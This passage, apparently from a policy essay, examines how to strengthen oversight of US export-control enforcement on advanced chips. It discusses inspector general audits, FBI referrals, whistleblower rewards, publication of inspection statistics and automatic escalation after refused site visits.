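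The inspector general's office has already exposed BIS's unfinished checks and poor records. By law, the commerce secretary generally can't stop its audits. The office opened an evaluation of BIS's oversight of advanced chips on 20 November 2026. An earlier review sampled 76 of 17,801 licences for China and found none that broke the rules, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Even if the sample was random, a sample that small can't confidently rule out that up to about 4% of the licences, or nearly 700, were improper.

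But an inspector general can only recommend changes, and BIS accepted just four of the six recommendations in the May 2026 audit, according to a summary by the Commerce Department OIG. The OIG's last permanent head resigned in January 2024 amid allegations of misconduct in the office, Government Executive (2024) reports, and the office has apparently had only temporary leaders since. President Trump dismissed inspectors general across the government in January 2025, and a temporary leader may be especially reluctant to offend the people who choose the permanent one. The Government Accountability Office would be a useful second reviewer, because it works for Congress and its head serves a 15-year term.

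Officers who took leads to the FBI, as CBS News reports, were in effect using it as a second inspectorate. One former law enforcement official said the Super Micro case began this way at BIS. The FBI has its own budget and answers to a different cabinet member, which is a stronger separation than MMS had after its first split. But it needs BIS's licence files and technical knowledge, and it would be safer for Congress to guarantee access than to rely on frustrated officers to share them. Congress should also set the second body's budget separately so that the commerce secretary can't cut it, though a president could still tell both agencies to stop.

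### Bringing in outsiders

The best sources on secret orders are whistleblowers among the people who receive them. American law protects federal employees who report lawbreaking or gross mismanagement to an inspector general or to Congress. Going to the press is riskier for a BIS officer, because the 2018 Act makes much licensing information confidential, and the law generally doesn't protect public disclosures that a statute forbids. The existing protection evidently doesn't reassure everyone, since the officials who spoke to CBS News asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals.

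Employees of chip companies could be even more valuable, since they may learn of a fraud before inspectors do. A 2025 Senate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay them 10% to 30% of the fines their information led to. Peters cited a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. At 10%, a tip that led to a settlement of that size would earn about $25 million, nearly 50 times the $510,000 bribe considered earlier. Such large rewards will attract false tips, so BIS would need enough staff to sort through them.

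Whistleblowers are less useful when a whole office shares the same attitude, because employees who think leniency is good cooperation see nothing to report. Danielle Brian of the watchdog group POGO told Congress that MMS largely saw itself as the industry's partner (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*).

Publication lets outsiders check an agency's work even when nobody inside speaks up. Anyone could see that additions to the Entity List had stopped, because BIS has to publish them. Much less is public about visits. Without naming companies under investigation, BIS could publish every quarter how many visits it requested, how long each took to arrange, how much computing power officers counted, and how many cases it closed without action. It should also publish the reason for each closure once secrecy is no longer needed.

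Members of Congress can see some of the confidential files. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren used a power in the export control statute to demand enforcement records, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). The 2018 Act gives this power to a committee's senior opposition member as well as its chair, so the opposition can still demand records when the president's party controls Congress. But legislators may be more interested in embarrassing the other party than in learning whether inspections work.

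Automatic escalation would make it harder for leaders to do nothing. BIS's 2022 policy on blocked checks only starts the process of listing a buyer, and officials can then stall that process. A bipartisan bill would speed up decisions on the Entity List, according to Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation's Entity List* (2026). Congress could go further by requiring exports to a buyer to stop on the 61st day after a refused visit, unless the commerce secretary signed a waiver and sent Congress the reasons.

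The waiver matters because enforcement can have consequences an inspector doesn't see. In late September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies, and less than two weeks later China announced a programme to limit American access to rare earth magnets. A president may reasonably decide that one refused visit is not worth such a dispute, but should have to put that decision in writing.

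The same deadline could apply when officers find chips missing. That rule would have forced an early decision on Megaspeed. A captured agency could still avoid triggering the deadline by never requesting an awkward visit. Congress could prevent this by having the inspector general choose some sites at random and requiring BIS to request visits to them.
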